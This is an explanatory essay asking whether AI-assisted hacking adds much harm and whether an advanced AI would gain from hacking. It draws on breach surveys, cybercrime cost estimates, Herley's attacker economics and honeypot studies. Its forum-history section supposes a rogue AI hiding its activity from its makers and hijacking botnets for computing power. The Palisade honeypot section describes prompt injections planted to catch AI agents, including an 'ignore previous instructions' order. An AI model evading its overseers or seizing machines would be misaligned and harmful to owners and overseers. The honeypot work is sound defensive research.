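# Would an advanced AI gain much from hacking an internet already under constant attack?

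## The argument and the terms it uses

Cybersecurity is the work of protecting computers, networks and data from people who want to read, alter or disable them without permission. Hostile traffic reaches internet-connected computers around the clock, but most services that depend on them keep running. AI models have recently become able to do parts of an attacker's job, such as finding flaws in software. Some people fear that an AI able to hack well would do great damage, or would use the skill to gain money and computing power for itself. Others answer that such an AI would be one more attacker among very many and would change little.

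An empty new web server that listens on the few network ports attackers try most will likely receive hundreds of thousands of automated hacking attempts a day. This estimate comes from Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware outbreak in 2017, in MalwareTech's essay *Machine Speed is a lie* (September 2026). Some of the traffic is still WannaCry, which has kept spreading long after it lost the ability to encrypt anything. The sceptical answer appeals to people because, if a server's owner can ignore all this, one more attacker may seem unlikely to change much.

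The answer depends partly on whether one counts attempts or compromises. An attempt is any hostile probe, login try or malicious message, whether or not it works. A compromise is an attempt that gives the attacker unauthorised access or control. Hutchins writes that when companies' security chiefs talk of millions or billions of attacks a day, they are usually counting routine automated attempts, which he calls background noise. Victims tend to be hurt most when a person follows up on a compromise.

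### One ransomware attack from start to finish

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so the attacker can demand money to make them readable again. Suppose a criminal group wants to extort a furniture maker with a few hundred employees.

The group first needs a way in. It may try phishing, which means sending messages that impersonate someone the recipient trusts, so that the recipient opens a harmful attachment or types a password into a fake page. Or it may look for a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker can use. An exploit is the code or procedure that uses a vulnerability to gain access. Suppose the maker of the company's remote-login software learned of a vulnerability in March and issued a patch, an update that removes it, but the company still has not installed the patch by May. The group can then use an exploit that other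 people have already worked out. Security specialists call a publicly known vulnerability like this an N-day. A zero-day is a vulnerability for which the software's maker has not yet issued a fix, so even a diligent company has nothing to install.

The group can also pay someone else for this stage. Hutchins lists phishing, malware and ready-made access to corporate networks among the services criminals sell one another. Much of the bulk work runs on botnets, which are networks of compromised machines under one controller. The Emotet botnet had infected 1.6 million systems by its takedown in January 2021, and it sent convincing emails from its victims' own mailboxes to people they knew.

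The group now controls one employee's computer. It can't demand much ransom for a single laptop, but it can demand more if it holds more machines and data. The attackers therefore move from machine to machine looking for an administrator's credentials, which would give them access to the whole network. According to Hutchins, human operators do most of this middle stage themselves, even if software handled the break-in. Once they have an administrator's powers, they copy valuable files, encrypt as many machines as they can reach and leave a demand for payment.

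The sequence from first access to the attackers' final goal is called an intrusion chain. The attackers have to complete every link, but the company can stop them at any one by filtering the email, installing the patch, isolating the first laptop as soon as an alarm goes off, or keeping administrators' passwords off ordinary machines. The effect of AI therefore depends on which link it improves. A group that already has more footholds than people to follow them up gains little from better phishing, but it could gain a great deal from a tool that replaced those people.

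A worm is malicious software that spreads from machine to machine without an operator. WannaCry was both a worm and ransomware, and it spread between networks without anyone having to click on anything. Hutchins cites estimates that it reached between 3 and 16 million computers. It encrypted only a couple of hundred thousand of them because he triggered its built-in off switch.

### The five premises

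Writers who doubt that AI hacking adds much danger usually defend a piece of the case and leave the rest implicit. Set out in full, it has five premises:

1. Attackers probe the internet constantly.
2. The internet withstands these attacks, so its defenses have proved themselves.
3. The danger of an AI attacker is only what it adds to the attacks that would happen anyway.
4. An AI adds little, because attackers already automate their work and do it cheaply.
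5. Defenders adjust to whatever the AI does add.

Constant probing is common ground, and anyone with a server can confirm it. The other premises all need some unpacking.

The baseline is the attacks, break-ins and losses that would occur without the AI. Uplift is the increase in an attacker's speed, reach or chance of success from using AI. Marginal risk is the harm that AI adds to the baseline, not the total harm from AI-assisted attacks. For example, ransomware causes $100 million in losses a year in a hypothetical country. After criminals there start using AI, yearly losses rise to $110 million, of which AI-assisted attacks cause $60 million. The marginal risk is $10 million, because the other $50 million replaced damage that criminals would have done by older means.

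Regulators and AI companies have to do the same subtraction when they decide how much AI-assisted crime should trigger new safeguards. *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, a technical report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, lists a 10% rise in cybercrime and a doubling among the possible thresholds. Nobody can choose between them without knowing how much cybercrime there is today, and published estimates of the worldwide damage vary widely. So the principle is sound as accounting, but it doesn't establish whether the result is large or small.

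The inference that the internet is strong because it has survived is weaker, since a system can also survive because no one has seriously attacked it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper about organisations that lag behind in security, describes their minimal spending as a bet that attackers have too little reason to target them. If so, part of the internet's good record reflects a lack of serious attacks. The paper predicts that AI will undermine this bet by changing what an additional attack costs, so that more attackers reach these organisations more often.

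The claim that defenses work well is also in tension with the claim that attacks are cheap and effective. An AI would add little harm if defenses stopped nearly everything, because its attacks would fail like everyone else's. It would also add little if criminals could already get in whenever they wanted, because there would be little harm left to add. These two reasons assume opposite conditions and need different evidence. A supporter of the argument can reconcile them by saying that individual companies are often breached while the internet as a whole keeps working. But then "the internet withstands attack" no longer means that any particular hospital or factory does.

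The main objection to the claim that automation has left AI nothing to do is that existing automation is good at repetition but poor at skilled work. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025), an essay on security technologist Bruce Schneier's website, Schneier on Security, lists four areas in which an AI agent could help an attacker: speed, scale, scope and sophistication. An agent that excels in one of these is useful even if the best human hackers remain better for now. An AI that reduces the skill, cost and time needed to find and exploit flaws would let average criminals buy expertise that is now rare. Sceptics are right that a botnet already supplies scale, but it doesn't supply the judgement of an experienced intruder, which the middle of the ransomware attack above still required.

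Schneier is optimistic about defenders, at least over the long run. He told Transformer, for its autumn 2025 article *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, that attackers and defenders can both use AI to find vulnerabilities, but defenders fix the ones they find. He imagined that within about ten years, programming tools would find such bugs before a product's release. *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, published on Schneier on Security in April 2026, develops a similar, deliberately hopeful picture.

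Yet he also told Transformer that the interim was "kind of scary", and the fifth premise is ambiguous about whether defenders will adjust in time or only eventually. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* argues that if AI lets attackers develop exploits sooner, it will not be enough for slow organisations to catch up with today's best defenders, because the standard will have risen.

### Two conclusions from the same premises

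People draw two conclusions from this argument. One is that an AI attacker would do society little extra harm, and the other is that an AI pursuing its own ends would gain little by hacking. The premises were meant to address harm to society, and they don't apply well to what the AI would gain.

The argument measures an AI's gain against the wrong baseline. Harm to society should be compared with the losses that would occur anyway, but an AI's gain has to be measured against what the AI had before. An AI that breaks into 5,000 computers barely changes world crime statistics, yet it has 5,000 more computers. Other attackers reduce that gain only where they compete for the same machines, or where their earlier attacks have led owners to close the easy ways in.

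The world's losses from hacking can also rise without any gain to an AI. Criminals using an AI as a tool, for example, might double those losses, but the AI would own nothing afterward. To show that an AI would gain little from hacking, one would have to examine its goals, how stolen machines could serve them, and whether it could achieve them more easily by other means.

### Where the argument comes from

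An early version of this debate took place in 2012 on an online forum about the risks of advanced AI. Some participants thought that a rogue AI could start by hacking millions of personal computers. A sceptic replied that this would require several things to be true at once. The AI would have to hide its activity from its makers, and its program would have to run well when split across many machines. It would have to use so little of each machine that owners noticed no slowdown, and every batch of captured machines would have to help it capture more. Another participant thought these conditions were much easier to meet than they seemed, because a botnet was already mining Bitcoin on other people's computers and an AI that hid itself would look like ordinary malware, which also hides itself.

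A second doubter in the same discussion expected defenses to improve. Researchers had built prototype operating systems with proofs of correctness, and he was ready to bet that within ten years most systems would be safe from remote exploits that need no user action. WannaCry, which needed none, appeared five years later. He also doubted that hacking would gain an AI much computing power. A hundred random computers on the internet, he said, might not give even ten times the useful power of one, because many programs need fast communication between their parts. Someone replied that an AI could just as well earn money and buy computing power, which would remove the need for hacking but would not make the AI much less worrying.

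The comparison with the US National Security Agency (NSA) dates from July 2014, when the first sceptic returned to the subject on the same forum to dispute a prediction that a superhuman machine, once connected to the internet, would be "everywhere moments later". The sceptic, who called himself a layman, proposed the NSA as a rough stand-in for a superintelligence. He argued that even if the president ordered the agency to take over the internet, it could not plant malicious software everywhere within moments. An AI might think so fast that moments felt like ten years, but he doubted that speed alone could replace the NSA's existing data and thousands of staff. A takeover within days seemed possible to him.

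Participants disputed the timing. They argued that lone criminals with no superhuman abilities were already building large botnets, and that the slow part of this work was preparation, which an AI could finish before it went online. Each takeover would then need only milliseconds, and each captured machine could attack others. A participant more sympathetic to the sceptic pointed out that different machines run different software. An exploit for Windows does not work on another manufacturer's router, so a single zero-day would mostly reach machines that botnets already hold. This does limit any single exploit, but an attacker with a large collection of them could get around the problem. Others thought the NSA example weakened the sceptic's case, since Edward Snowden's disclosures the year before suggested that the agency could already get into almost any connected machine it wanted.

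By the end, the participants were mostly disputing the word "moments", and one had already pointed out that for safety it hardly matters whether a takeover lasts seconds or minutes. The exchange is more useful for how it treats ordinary criminals. Those who feared the AI cited the criminals' success as proof that the internet is easy to attack, and held that the burden of proof fell on anyone who expected its security to improve. Later sceptics cited the same criminals to argue that one more attacker would matter little.

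The forum also produced a rough price for the computing power an AI could gain. The sceptic had asked whether an AI could steal as much as was used to render the film *Avatar*, about 35,000 processor cores and 104 terabytes of memory. Someone worked out that half the capacity of 52,000 cheap desktops would be enough. Botnets of 12,000 machines then rented for about $500 a month, so five would cost $2,500 a month. The prices are old and the machines would have communicated slowly, but the estimate shows how an attacker could acquire a lot of hardware without visibly changing global damage figures.

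Five years later, the argument had moved from intelligence agencies to petty crime. In The Next Web's *Fears of AI-powered hacking are misplaced* (2019), a writer who studied dark web markets argued that criminals did not need AI because business was booming without it. They bought stolen passwords and used automated tools to try them on one service after another. Where websites used CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to tell people from programs, criminals trained small image-recognition models to read the distorted letters. Harder picture puzzles would have taken more data and expertise to solve, and it was easier to accept some failures. Phishing and malware already worked well enough with simple automation and a criminal's own labour, which cost less than building more advanced tools.

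Much of that reasoning depended on what AI cost in 2019, when an attacker who wanted to use it had to collect data and train a model. In 2026, criminals can use general-purpose models that other people have trained, and those models can do far more. *Who Pays?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes models such as Anthropic's Mythos as increasingly able to find, attack and patch both zero-day and N-day vulnerabilities with minimal human oversight. The 2019 article's assumption that criminals choose the cheapest option that is good enough still holds. The article does not support the idea that defenses have proved effective, since its author complained that bad passwords and careless clicking let even unskilled attackers make a living.

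### Who holds which parts of it now

John Halstead, a research fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, told Transformer in 2025 that his team leaned towards the "cyber-chill" view. He starts from the usual damage done by cyberattacks, which he finds modest on a world scale, even counting the costliest attack on record. That commits him to something like the second and third premises, with survival measured in money. But his reason for expecting little from AI differed from the fourth premise. He thought that breaking into the most important systems set "a very high capability bar", which the models of the time could not clear. That reason weakens as models improve, unlike the claim that attacks are already cheap.

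His later work, published in GovAI's *Threat Modeling* series, treats the question as open. It includes the cybercrime estimate of March 2026, with Kamile Lukosiute and Luca Righetti, and *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a July 2026 report with Righetti. The July report models how AI could help attackers build data-destroying worms like WannaCry. It identifies the main bottleneck as "elite exploits", which work on widely used software, spread without any action by a user and give the attacker extensive control. An AI that supplied such exploits would give attackers something scarce, so the abundance of cheap attacks elsewhere would be no reassurance.

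Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, objects to reasoning from the record at all. She told Transformer that people have never used language models in this way before, so there are no past cases from which to estimate the risk, and "we might feel safer than we are". Her point is a reason not to treat a low historical average as a forecast, but it is not by itself a reason to think the true figure is high.

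Hutchins comes closest to the whole argument, but he flatly rejects its most comforting part, the claim that today's defenses have proved themselves. He agrees that attacks are constant and that attackers automated most of them long ago. He also thinks AI has added little so far, because criminals can buy better and cheaper tools as services, and intruders were getting faster for years before chatbots existed. But attackers "were already winning before AI", according to MalwareTech, and many never bothered to automate the middle of a ransomware attack because they succeed often enough by hand. Hutchins thinks defenders can absorb what AI adds if they first do the basics, such as limiting what each account may do and keeping credentials out of an intruder's reach, but in his experience many organisations have not done so.

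## How often the internet is attacked, and how much harm results

The number of attempted attacks is not enough to work out how many compromise a system or how much money victims lose. Attempts are the easiest of the three to measure because decoy systems can record them.

### Counting attempts with decoys

A honeypot is a decoy computer set up to record attacks. Legitimate users have no reason to connect to it, so its owner can treat nearly every connection as hostile. Many honeypots only imitate a weakly protected machine. An attacker who guesses the password sees what looks like a command line and gets plausible replies to any commands they type. The software logs everything, and the honeypot contains nothing of value.

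*LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2025) describes a honeypot designed to detect AI agents, which an ordinary honeypot doesn't distinguish from other visitors. In these agents, a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, chooses each command after reading the result of the last. Reworr and Volkov worked with Palisade Research, an organisation that studies hacking by AI systems. They adapted Cowrie, a standard open-source honeypot that imitates SSH, the usual service for logging in to a server remotely. They ran it on ten internet addresses in various countries, listed it on search engines that hackers use to find targets, and gave it tempting domain names, including one that suggested a government defense project.

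Reworr and Volkov then planted written instructions in the login banner, in the output of common commands and in some of the files. A conventional bot runs a fixed script and is unaffected by these instructions, but a language model may follow them, a weakness known as prompt injection. A curious person might follow them too, so the researchers also timed the replies. Agents they built on OpenAI's GPT-4o for testing replied in 1.2 seconds on average and usually within 1.7 seconds, while a person needs several seconds to read and type. Reworr and Volkov counted a visitor who followed the instructions as a potential agent, and one who also replied quickly as a confirmed agent.

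In about three months, the system recorded 8,130,731 attempts and 8 potential agents, roughly one agent per million attempts. By December 2025, the project's public dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, showed 16,629,593 attempts, with 14 potential agents and 3 confirmed ones. The 14 detections came from seven internet addresses, two of them almost adjacent, so there may have been fewer attackers than detections.

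This is decent evidence that, through 2025, agents choosing their own commands made up almost none of the bulk traffic reaching cheap servers. It is weak evidence about other uses of AI. The method could also miss some of the agents it was built to detect, because it catches only those that obey the planted text. In the preliminary tests, a crude order to ignore previous instructions worked 82% of the time on one design of GPT-4o agent and 6% of the time on another. A message presented as important worked every time on both, but attackers in late 2025 had access to newer models, and developers have been trying to make models resist planted instructions like these.

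Timing is also an imperfect check. One visitor followed the trap's instructions but typically took about four seconds between commands, and Reworr and Volkov suspected it was a person who happened to comply. An agent whose model deliberates before each command would show similar delays. Even in a session that passed both tests, the median reply time was 1.72 seconds, right at the limit, and the visitor never revealed its operator's instructions.

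An agent may also recognise the honeypot and leave. *Say Shibboleth* (2026), a paper on identifying the models behind AI-driven attacks, cites a test in which an automated hacking agent identified open-source honeypots in 19% of cases, and in 97% when its prompt included specific clues to look for. Cowrie is open source, so an attacker who added such clues to the prompt could probably keep an agent out of Palisade's count.

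The biggest gap in the honeypot data is attacks in which AI helps but never logs in itself. If a criminal asks a chatbot to write a script and runs it against a million servers, honeypots record ordinary bot traffic. Reworr and Volkov deliberately excluded such AI-assisted tools. They also noted that attackers pursuing a well-protected target might use more sophisticated methods, which a decoy SSH server would not record. The dashboard's 14 potential agents are therefore closer to a minimum count of AI that logs in itself than to an estimate of all AI-assisted hacking, although a few of the 14 could be humans.

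*OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026), a newer honeypot study, imitated servers running Ollama, a program that lets people run language models on their own machines. Over 84 days, four deployments in cloud and university networks recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 addresses. Most came from automated programs that found servers, identified their software and listed the models on them. Some visitors also tried to run their own code, install cryptocurrency miners, read restricted files or tie up the machine's resources. The study shows that routine scanning has already spread to a fairly new kind of server. It measures attacks on AI servers regardless of who or what carried them out, so it doesn't update Palisade's count of AI attackers.

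Daily totals from different decoys are hard to compare. Palisade's ten addresses each received about 9,000 attempts a day, while the Ollama decoys received about 3,500 a day in total. Hutchins estimates that an empty web server receives hundreds of thousands a day. Much of the difference is probably because the decoys offered different services and their owners counted attempts differently.

### Why surviving many attempts proves little

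A server that has survived a million attempts sounds strong. Whether it really is depends on how much the attempts differed from one another.

If attempts are independent and each has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of a thousand succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. But if an attacker sends copies of a single exploit for a flaw that the server doesn't have, all of them will fail, however many are sent.

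The same average success rate can leave very different numbers of servers compromised. If a thousand servers each face a thousand attempts, a 0.1% success rate means that about a thousand of the million attempts succeed. When each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance, attackers get into about 632 of the servers. When every attempt uses the same exploit and only one server has the flaw, all the successful attempts are on that server.

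Real traffic is much more like the repeated exploit. The busiest address on Palisade's dashboard made 156,368 attempts, and the top ten made about 808,000, nearly 5% of the total. The Ollama decoys averaged around 100 interactions per source. Every copy of WannaCry still circulating tries to exploit the same flaw, so a computer with the right patch is safe from all of them. Password guessing falls in between. Each guess is new, so repeated attempts can eventually find a weak password, but turning off password logins blocks every guess.

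A statistical rule of thumb is that if *n* independent trials all fail, one can be 95% confident that the chance of success per trial is below about 3/*n*. If a server survives a thousand independent attempts, the chance of success per attempt is therefore probably under 0.3%, which is some reason to trust the server. But if the thousand attempts were one attack repeated, *n* is effectively 1 and the rule gives no useful limit.

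A good record is therefore reassuring about an AI that only sends familiar attacks more often, but it provides almost no evidence about an AI that finds flaws nobody has tried before.

### How many attempts become compromises

Researchers can learn how often attackers get in by surveying a random sample of organisations. The newest large example is the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the Home Office. Interviewers questioned 2,112 businesses, along with charities and educational institutions, between August and December 2025.

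The survey's best-known figure is that 43% of businesses, about 612,000 of them, reported a "breach or attack" in the previous 12 months. It would be a mistake to read this as a compromise rate, because it includes attacks that never got past an organisation's defenses. For about half of the affected businesses, phishing was the only kind they saw. Stricter definitions give much smaller numbers:

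| What happened in the previous 12 months | Share of UK businesses |
|---|---|
| Any breach or attack, including blocked ones | 43% |
| At least one cyber crime | 19% |
| A breach or attack with a bad outcome, such as lost files or stolen money | about 8% |
| At least one cyber crime other than phishing | 3% |
| Ransomware with a ransom demand | 1% |

Even the 19% includes some failed attacks. The survey counts a phishing message as a crime if an employee engaged with it, such as by opening an attachment, or if the sender targeted that particular organisation, whether or not anyone engaged with it. The 3% comes closest to a compromise rate. It covers hacking, ransomware, other malicious software and attacks that flood a service with traffic until it fails. It is still only a rough measure, because flooding a website gives the attacker no access to it. The figure can also miss cases where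 an employee gave an attacker access by typing a password into a fake page, if no further crime came to light.

DSIT and the Home Office estimated that UK businesses experienced about 5.19 million cyber crimes in the year, all but about 70,000 of them phishing. The median victim experienced three crimes, but the average was 19 because 5% of victims experienced a hundred or more.

These results give the sceptic some support. Nearly half of businesses notice hostile activity in a year, but few report a serious intrusion. The share of large businesses reporting a crime other than phishing fell from 15% to 6% in a year. However, organisations can report only what they notice, and small firms often have little monitoring. The survey also left out sole traders and public bodies outside education, such as NHS hospitals. Interviewing ended in December 2025, so the results can't reflect any effects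 of the more capable models of 2026.

Another way to study compromises is to collect known cases. The US telecoms company Verizon does this every year with data from investigators, insurers and police forces. Its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 31,000 security incidents, mostly from 2025. Verizon defines an incident as an event that compromises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information, and a breach as an incident in which an unauthorised party is confirmed to have obtained data. More than 22,000 of the incidents, in 145 countries, were breaches.

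Ransomware featured in 48% of these breaches, while 1% of UK businesses reported it. The two percentages have different denominators. Verizon's data covers only organisations that attackers have already harmed, so the 48% doesn't measure a company's chance of suffering a ransomware breach. The data also leaves out failed attacks, so nobody can use it to calculate how often attacks succeed.

The cases are more useful for showing how intruders get in. Verizon found that exploiting a vulnerability was the first step in 31% of breaches, phishing in 16% and the abuse of stolen credentials in 13%. In the UK survey, phishing made up the great majority of the attacks businesses noticed. The most common kind of attack is evidently not the one that leads to the most breaches, so an AI that improved a rarer kind could matter more than that kind's share of attacks suggests.

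Collections of known breaches are also biased against the sceptic, because failed attacks and secure systems don't make the news. Security researchers build reputations on exploits that work, and some of the best-known demonstrations need very convenient conditions. One method gets data out of a server with no network connection by varying the speed of its hard drive so that a microphone can pick up the signal, but this helps only an attacker who already controls the server and has a microphone nearby. Someone who follows security through the news will probably think computers are easier to break into than they are.

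A random survey largely avoids this problem because it includes the 57% of UK businesses that reported no breach or attack. Loss estimates based on publicised cases still have the problem, and some of these estimates are enormous.

### What the attacks cost

For most victims the cost is small. DSIT and the Home Office asked businesses that had noticed a breach or attack to estimate the cost of the most disruptive one. The median answer was £0, and the 95th percentile was £4,000. Nearly three-quarters of these businesses needed no time to get back to normal. Among those that suffered a bad outcome, the median cost was £560, but for the medium and large firms in that group the 90th percentile was £83,600.

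A few cases can therefore outweigh all the others. One large travel company told the interviewers that criminals had researched an individual for 12 months before making a fraudulent phone call, and had nearly stolen half a million pounds. Another large firm blocks over a thousand phishing messages a week, and years of those could cost less than one successful call like that. Luck partly determines whether a survey of two thousand businesses includes such a case, and the average cost it reports will vary widely as a result.

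*Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, GovAI, March 2026) estimates total worldwide losses from cybercrime. It first reviews 27 earlier estimates, which ranged from tens of billions of dollars a year to tens of trillions. Seven of these came directly from their sources, and the GovAI team calculated the other 20 from published data.

Much of that range comes from differences in method. People who complained to the FBI about internet crime in 2024 reported losing $16.6 billion. To estimate the world total, one can multiply this by 3.8, the ratio of world GDP to US GDP, and then correct for victims who never complain. The result is about $630 billion if only 10% complain and about $70 billion if 90% do.

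The highest estimates come from three models that the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, published in 2018, with totals of $799 billion, $10.1 trillion and $22.5 trillion. The first two leave out the probability of an attack, so they describe only what attackers could destroy. The second treats every asset as exposed, which RAND noted would include a cornfield. The third assumes that businesses in general lose a similar fraction of their revenue to that lost in about 900 incidents serious enough to enter a commercial database. Lukosiute and colleagues point out that $22.5 trillion would be about 22% of world GDP.

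Their own estimate is about $200 billion a year for individuals, $200 billion for businesses and other organisations, and $100 billion for defense. It counts money that goes to criminals, the cost of responding to incidents and spending on prevention.

The business figure starts from the previous year's UK survey. In it, 43% of businesses reported a breach or attack, 16% of those had a bad outcome, and the worst incident cost that last group £8,260 on average. Multiplying these and converting to dollars gives $726 per business, including the businesses that lost nothing. Four more multiplications lead to the world total:

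- by 3, because a business may have several costly incidents in a year and the survey priced only the worst;
- by 1.4 million, the number of UK businesses with employees;
- by 1.8, to add the public sector in proportion to its share of the economy;
- by 32, the ratio of world GDP to UK GDP.

The product is a little under $180 billion, which the team rounds to $200 billion.

The factor of 3 is a judgement. The survey answers imply that an affected business experienced roughly 20 attacks a year. The total would be about $60 billion if only the worst attack cost anything, which would make the factor 1, and about $1.2 trillion if all 20 were equally bad. The GovAI team reasonably thinks the true total is nearer the low end, since most attacks cost nothing and the worst one probably accounts for much of the damage.

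The £8,260 average is also unreliable. Fewer than 80 large businesses contributed cost data, and the survey's "large" category runs from 250 employees to more than 100,000, so one giant employer could change the average. The survey's publishers had already warned against extrapolating from their cost data, and in the 2026 edition they stopped reporting average costs, saying that such a skewed distribution makes the average unreliable. GovAI's business estimate therefore depends on a kind of figure that the survey no longer publishes. The median would not be a good substitute, because it is £0 and would leave out the losses that matter most.

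To estimate individuals' losses, the team used a 2020 survey by Breen and colleagues, which asked about 10,000 American adults about six crimes, including goods that never arrived, bank card fraud and extortion. Losses averaged $49 per adult per year, including adults who lost nothing, or about $61 after adjusting for inflation. The six crimes made up roughly 30% of the cybercrimes against individuals reported to the FBI, so the team divided the $61 by 0.3 to cover the rest. Multiplying the result by 267 million American adults, and then by 3.8 to cover the world, gives about $207 billion per year.

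Lukosiute and colleagues divide by 30% in this calculation, but they list 14% among its inputs. They write that the six crimes' share had fallen to 14% by 2024, as investment and cryptocurrency scams grew. Dividing by 14% would raise the estimate for individuals to about $440 billion and the overall total from $500 billion to roughly $740 billion.

The defense figure is the crudest. Three market research firms put worldwide cybersecurity spending in 2024 at $155 billion, $193 billion and $244 billion, in reports whose methods the GovAI team could not check. The team took $200 billion as a midpoint and assumed that half of it paid for responding to incidents, which the business estimate already includes. The remaining $100 billion is part of what people pay to keep attacks from succeeding, not damage from successful ones, so it belongs in any account of how the internet "withstands" attacks.

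The total of about $500 billion is around half a percent of world GDP. The team's 90% interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion, which is too wide to reveal a modest rise caused by AI. Scaling by GDP assumes that a dollar of economic activity attracts as much crime in Brazil or Russia as in Britain or the United States, which adds an error that is hard to estimate. Data from the Russian security firm Kaspersky suggest that ransomware, for example, is less common in and around Russia, probably because many of the gangs operate from there.

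The $500 billion also includes losses that didn't come from hacking. Most of the six crimes in the American survey are forms of fraud, and some fraud involves no break-in, such as taking payment for goods and never shipping them. The GovAI team includes fraud because criminals often use stolen data to commit it, and because police forces expect AI to make it worse. That is sensible for judging AI-assisted crime in general, but the baseline for an AI that breaks into computers must be smaller, and the estimate doesn't separate it out.

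Other omissions have the opposite effect and lower the figure. The team tried to leave out lost business, stolen trade secrets and damage to reputation, because estimates of these depend heavily on judgement. The cost of espionage is especially hard to estimate. In the Chinese state campaign known as Volt Typhoon, intruders kept access to some American networks for up to five years before they were discovered. A victim surveyed during that time could have truthfully answered that it had noticed no breach and lost no money.

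## Why most vulnerable computers escape serious attack

Most internet users ignore most security advice, yet most of them come to no serious harm in a given year. Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research tried to explain this in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011). Security specialists often reason that a system is only as strong as its weakest link, since an attacker will look for that link and use it. If that were true for everyone, careless people would lose money all the time.

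Herley's *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* faults the textbook model of one attacker and one defender, in which Mallory tries every attack he knows on Alice until one works, so Alice has to block them all. About two billion people were online when Herley wrote the paper. Even with two million criminals, there would be a thousand users for each criminal, so most people can't have a persistent attacker of their own.

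Attackers therefore have to choose, and those who want money need to make a profit on average. Herley writes the condition as

E{G} − C > 0

where E{G} is the average gain from an attack and C is the average cost. The average gain counts the attacks that fail. The cost includes finding suitable victims and turning access into money, as well as breaking in. Florêncio and Herley give the example of a dog's name. Knowing it would occasionally get an attacker into someone's bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than those few accounts are worth. Such a password is weak, yet it is fairly safe from anyone who attacks strangers for a living.

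This weakens the sceptic's second premise most when attacks become cheaper, because computers that were protected only by being unprofitable to attack may become profitable targets. Strong defenses would still stop the cheaper attacks.

### Attacks that scale and attacks that don't

Herley sorts attacks by how their cost grows with the number of targets. Let C(N) be the cost of attacking N targets. An attack is scalable if doubling the number of targets adds very little to the cost, or C(2N) ≪ 2·C(N). Bulk phishing and worms are scalable. A targeted attack needs separate effort for each victim, so its cost grows in proportion to N.

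Herley told a workshop in 2010 that with a scalable attack, "you attack everyone as often as possible" (Threatpost, *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*). This is why even an empty server receives constant attack traffic. But a campaign that reaches millions of people is easy to notice, so defenders respond to it and other criminals copy it.

A targeted attacker reaches far fewer people than a mass attacker and has to earn more from each. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley argues that targeted attacks are profitable only if a few people hold most of the value and the attacker can identify them. The attacker then ignores nearly everyone else, however poor their security.

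A criminal could try to combine the two by adding personal details to a mass mailing. Roitzsch (2010), in *Plight of the Targeted Attacker*, a set of slides on Herley's paper, gives an example in which such details multiply the yield by 4.5. In that example, the details are worth adding only if they raise the cost per target by less than $0.00002, which is too little to pay for researching a stranger by hand.

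Language models have made researching targets much cheaper. In an experiment described in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), an AI tool looked up volunteers online and wrote each an email. Of those who received a fully automated email, 54% clicked the link, compared with 12% of those who received ordinary spam. The tool cost about 4 cents per email, while the researchers needed about 34 minutes per target to do the same work by hand. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) puts the cost of writing a personalised email from details already collected at 0.2 to 0.4 cents.

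Even 0.2 cents is a hundred times the limit in Roitzsch's example, which is so low because the ordinary messages earned only about $6 per million. If income rises in proportion to clicks, spending 4 cents to personalise each email pays off once a million ordinary emails would earn more than about $11,000. Doing the work by hand at $15 an hour would pay off only above about $2.4 million. Many crimes could fall between those two figures, and for them AI makes personalisation affordable for the first time. The experiment had only 101 participants, all affiliated with universities, and it measured clicks rather than stolen money, so the true thresholds could be quite different.

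### Finding the few people worth attacking

An attacker can also lose money by choosing the wrong people. In Herley's model, a fraction *d* of the population would be profitable victims, and the attacker needs at least a share *T* of attacks to succeed. He can't see directly who is profitable, so he relies on clues such as address and occupation. When *d* is small, Bayes' theorem gives approximately:

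chance that someone with the clue is profitable ≈ *d* × (frequency of the clue among profitable people ÷ its frequency among everyone else)

This chance has to be at least *T*, so the clue must be about *T*/*d* times as common among profitable victims as among other people. For example, if one person in 10,000 is profitable and one attack in 20 must succeed, the clue must be about 500 times as common (1/20 divided by 1/10,000).

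A population of a million would contain 100 profitable victims. Even if all 100 had the clue, the attack would lose money if more than about 1,900 other people had it too. Few real tests are that selective. In figures Herley cites, mammograms come back positive for 94% of women with breast cancer and 6.5% of women without it, a ratio of 14.5. Doctors have had decades and millions of cases to refine that test, while a criminal has to find victims before he can learn what they have in common.

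Some criminals get victims to identify themselves. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, points out that these scam emails cost almost nothing to send, but every reply leads to a long correspondence. A ridiculous story puts off nearly everyone who would eventually have become suspicious, so the scammer spends his time on the most gullible.

When attempts cost less, an attacker can be less selective and still break even, even if nobody's defenses have weakened. If a success brings in $1,000 and an attempt costs $50, he breaks even with one success in 20. If an attempt costs $5, he needs only one success in 200, so the required ratio falls from 500 to 50 and he can approach 20,000 people to reach the same 100 victims. At 10 cents per attempt, *T* equals *d* and the ratio is 1, so he can break even by attacking all million people without any clue about who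 is vulnerable.

The effect may be even larger, because *d* is not fixed. Someone whose account would yield only $20 becomes worth attacking when the cost of an attempt falls from $50 to $5. AI may also find better clues, for example by reading what people post about themselves. In *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, the published version of his article, Herley joked that criminals who could pick victims with a ratio of 5,000 should consider leaving crime for machine learning, but criminals can now rent machine learning services.

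These numbers are illustrative. Herley noted that hardly anyone had studied how attackers choose targets, so the model can show how a change in cost affects the choice, but not how many real people that change would expose. The example also assumes that the $1,000 stays the same no matter how many people the attacker robs.

### Turning access into money

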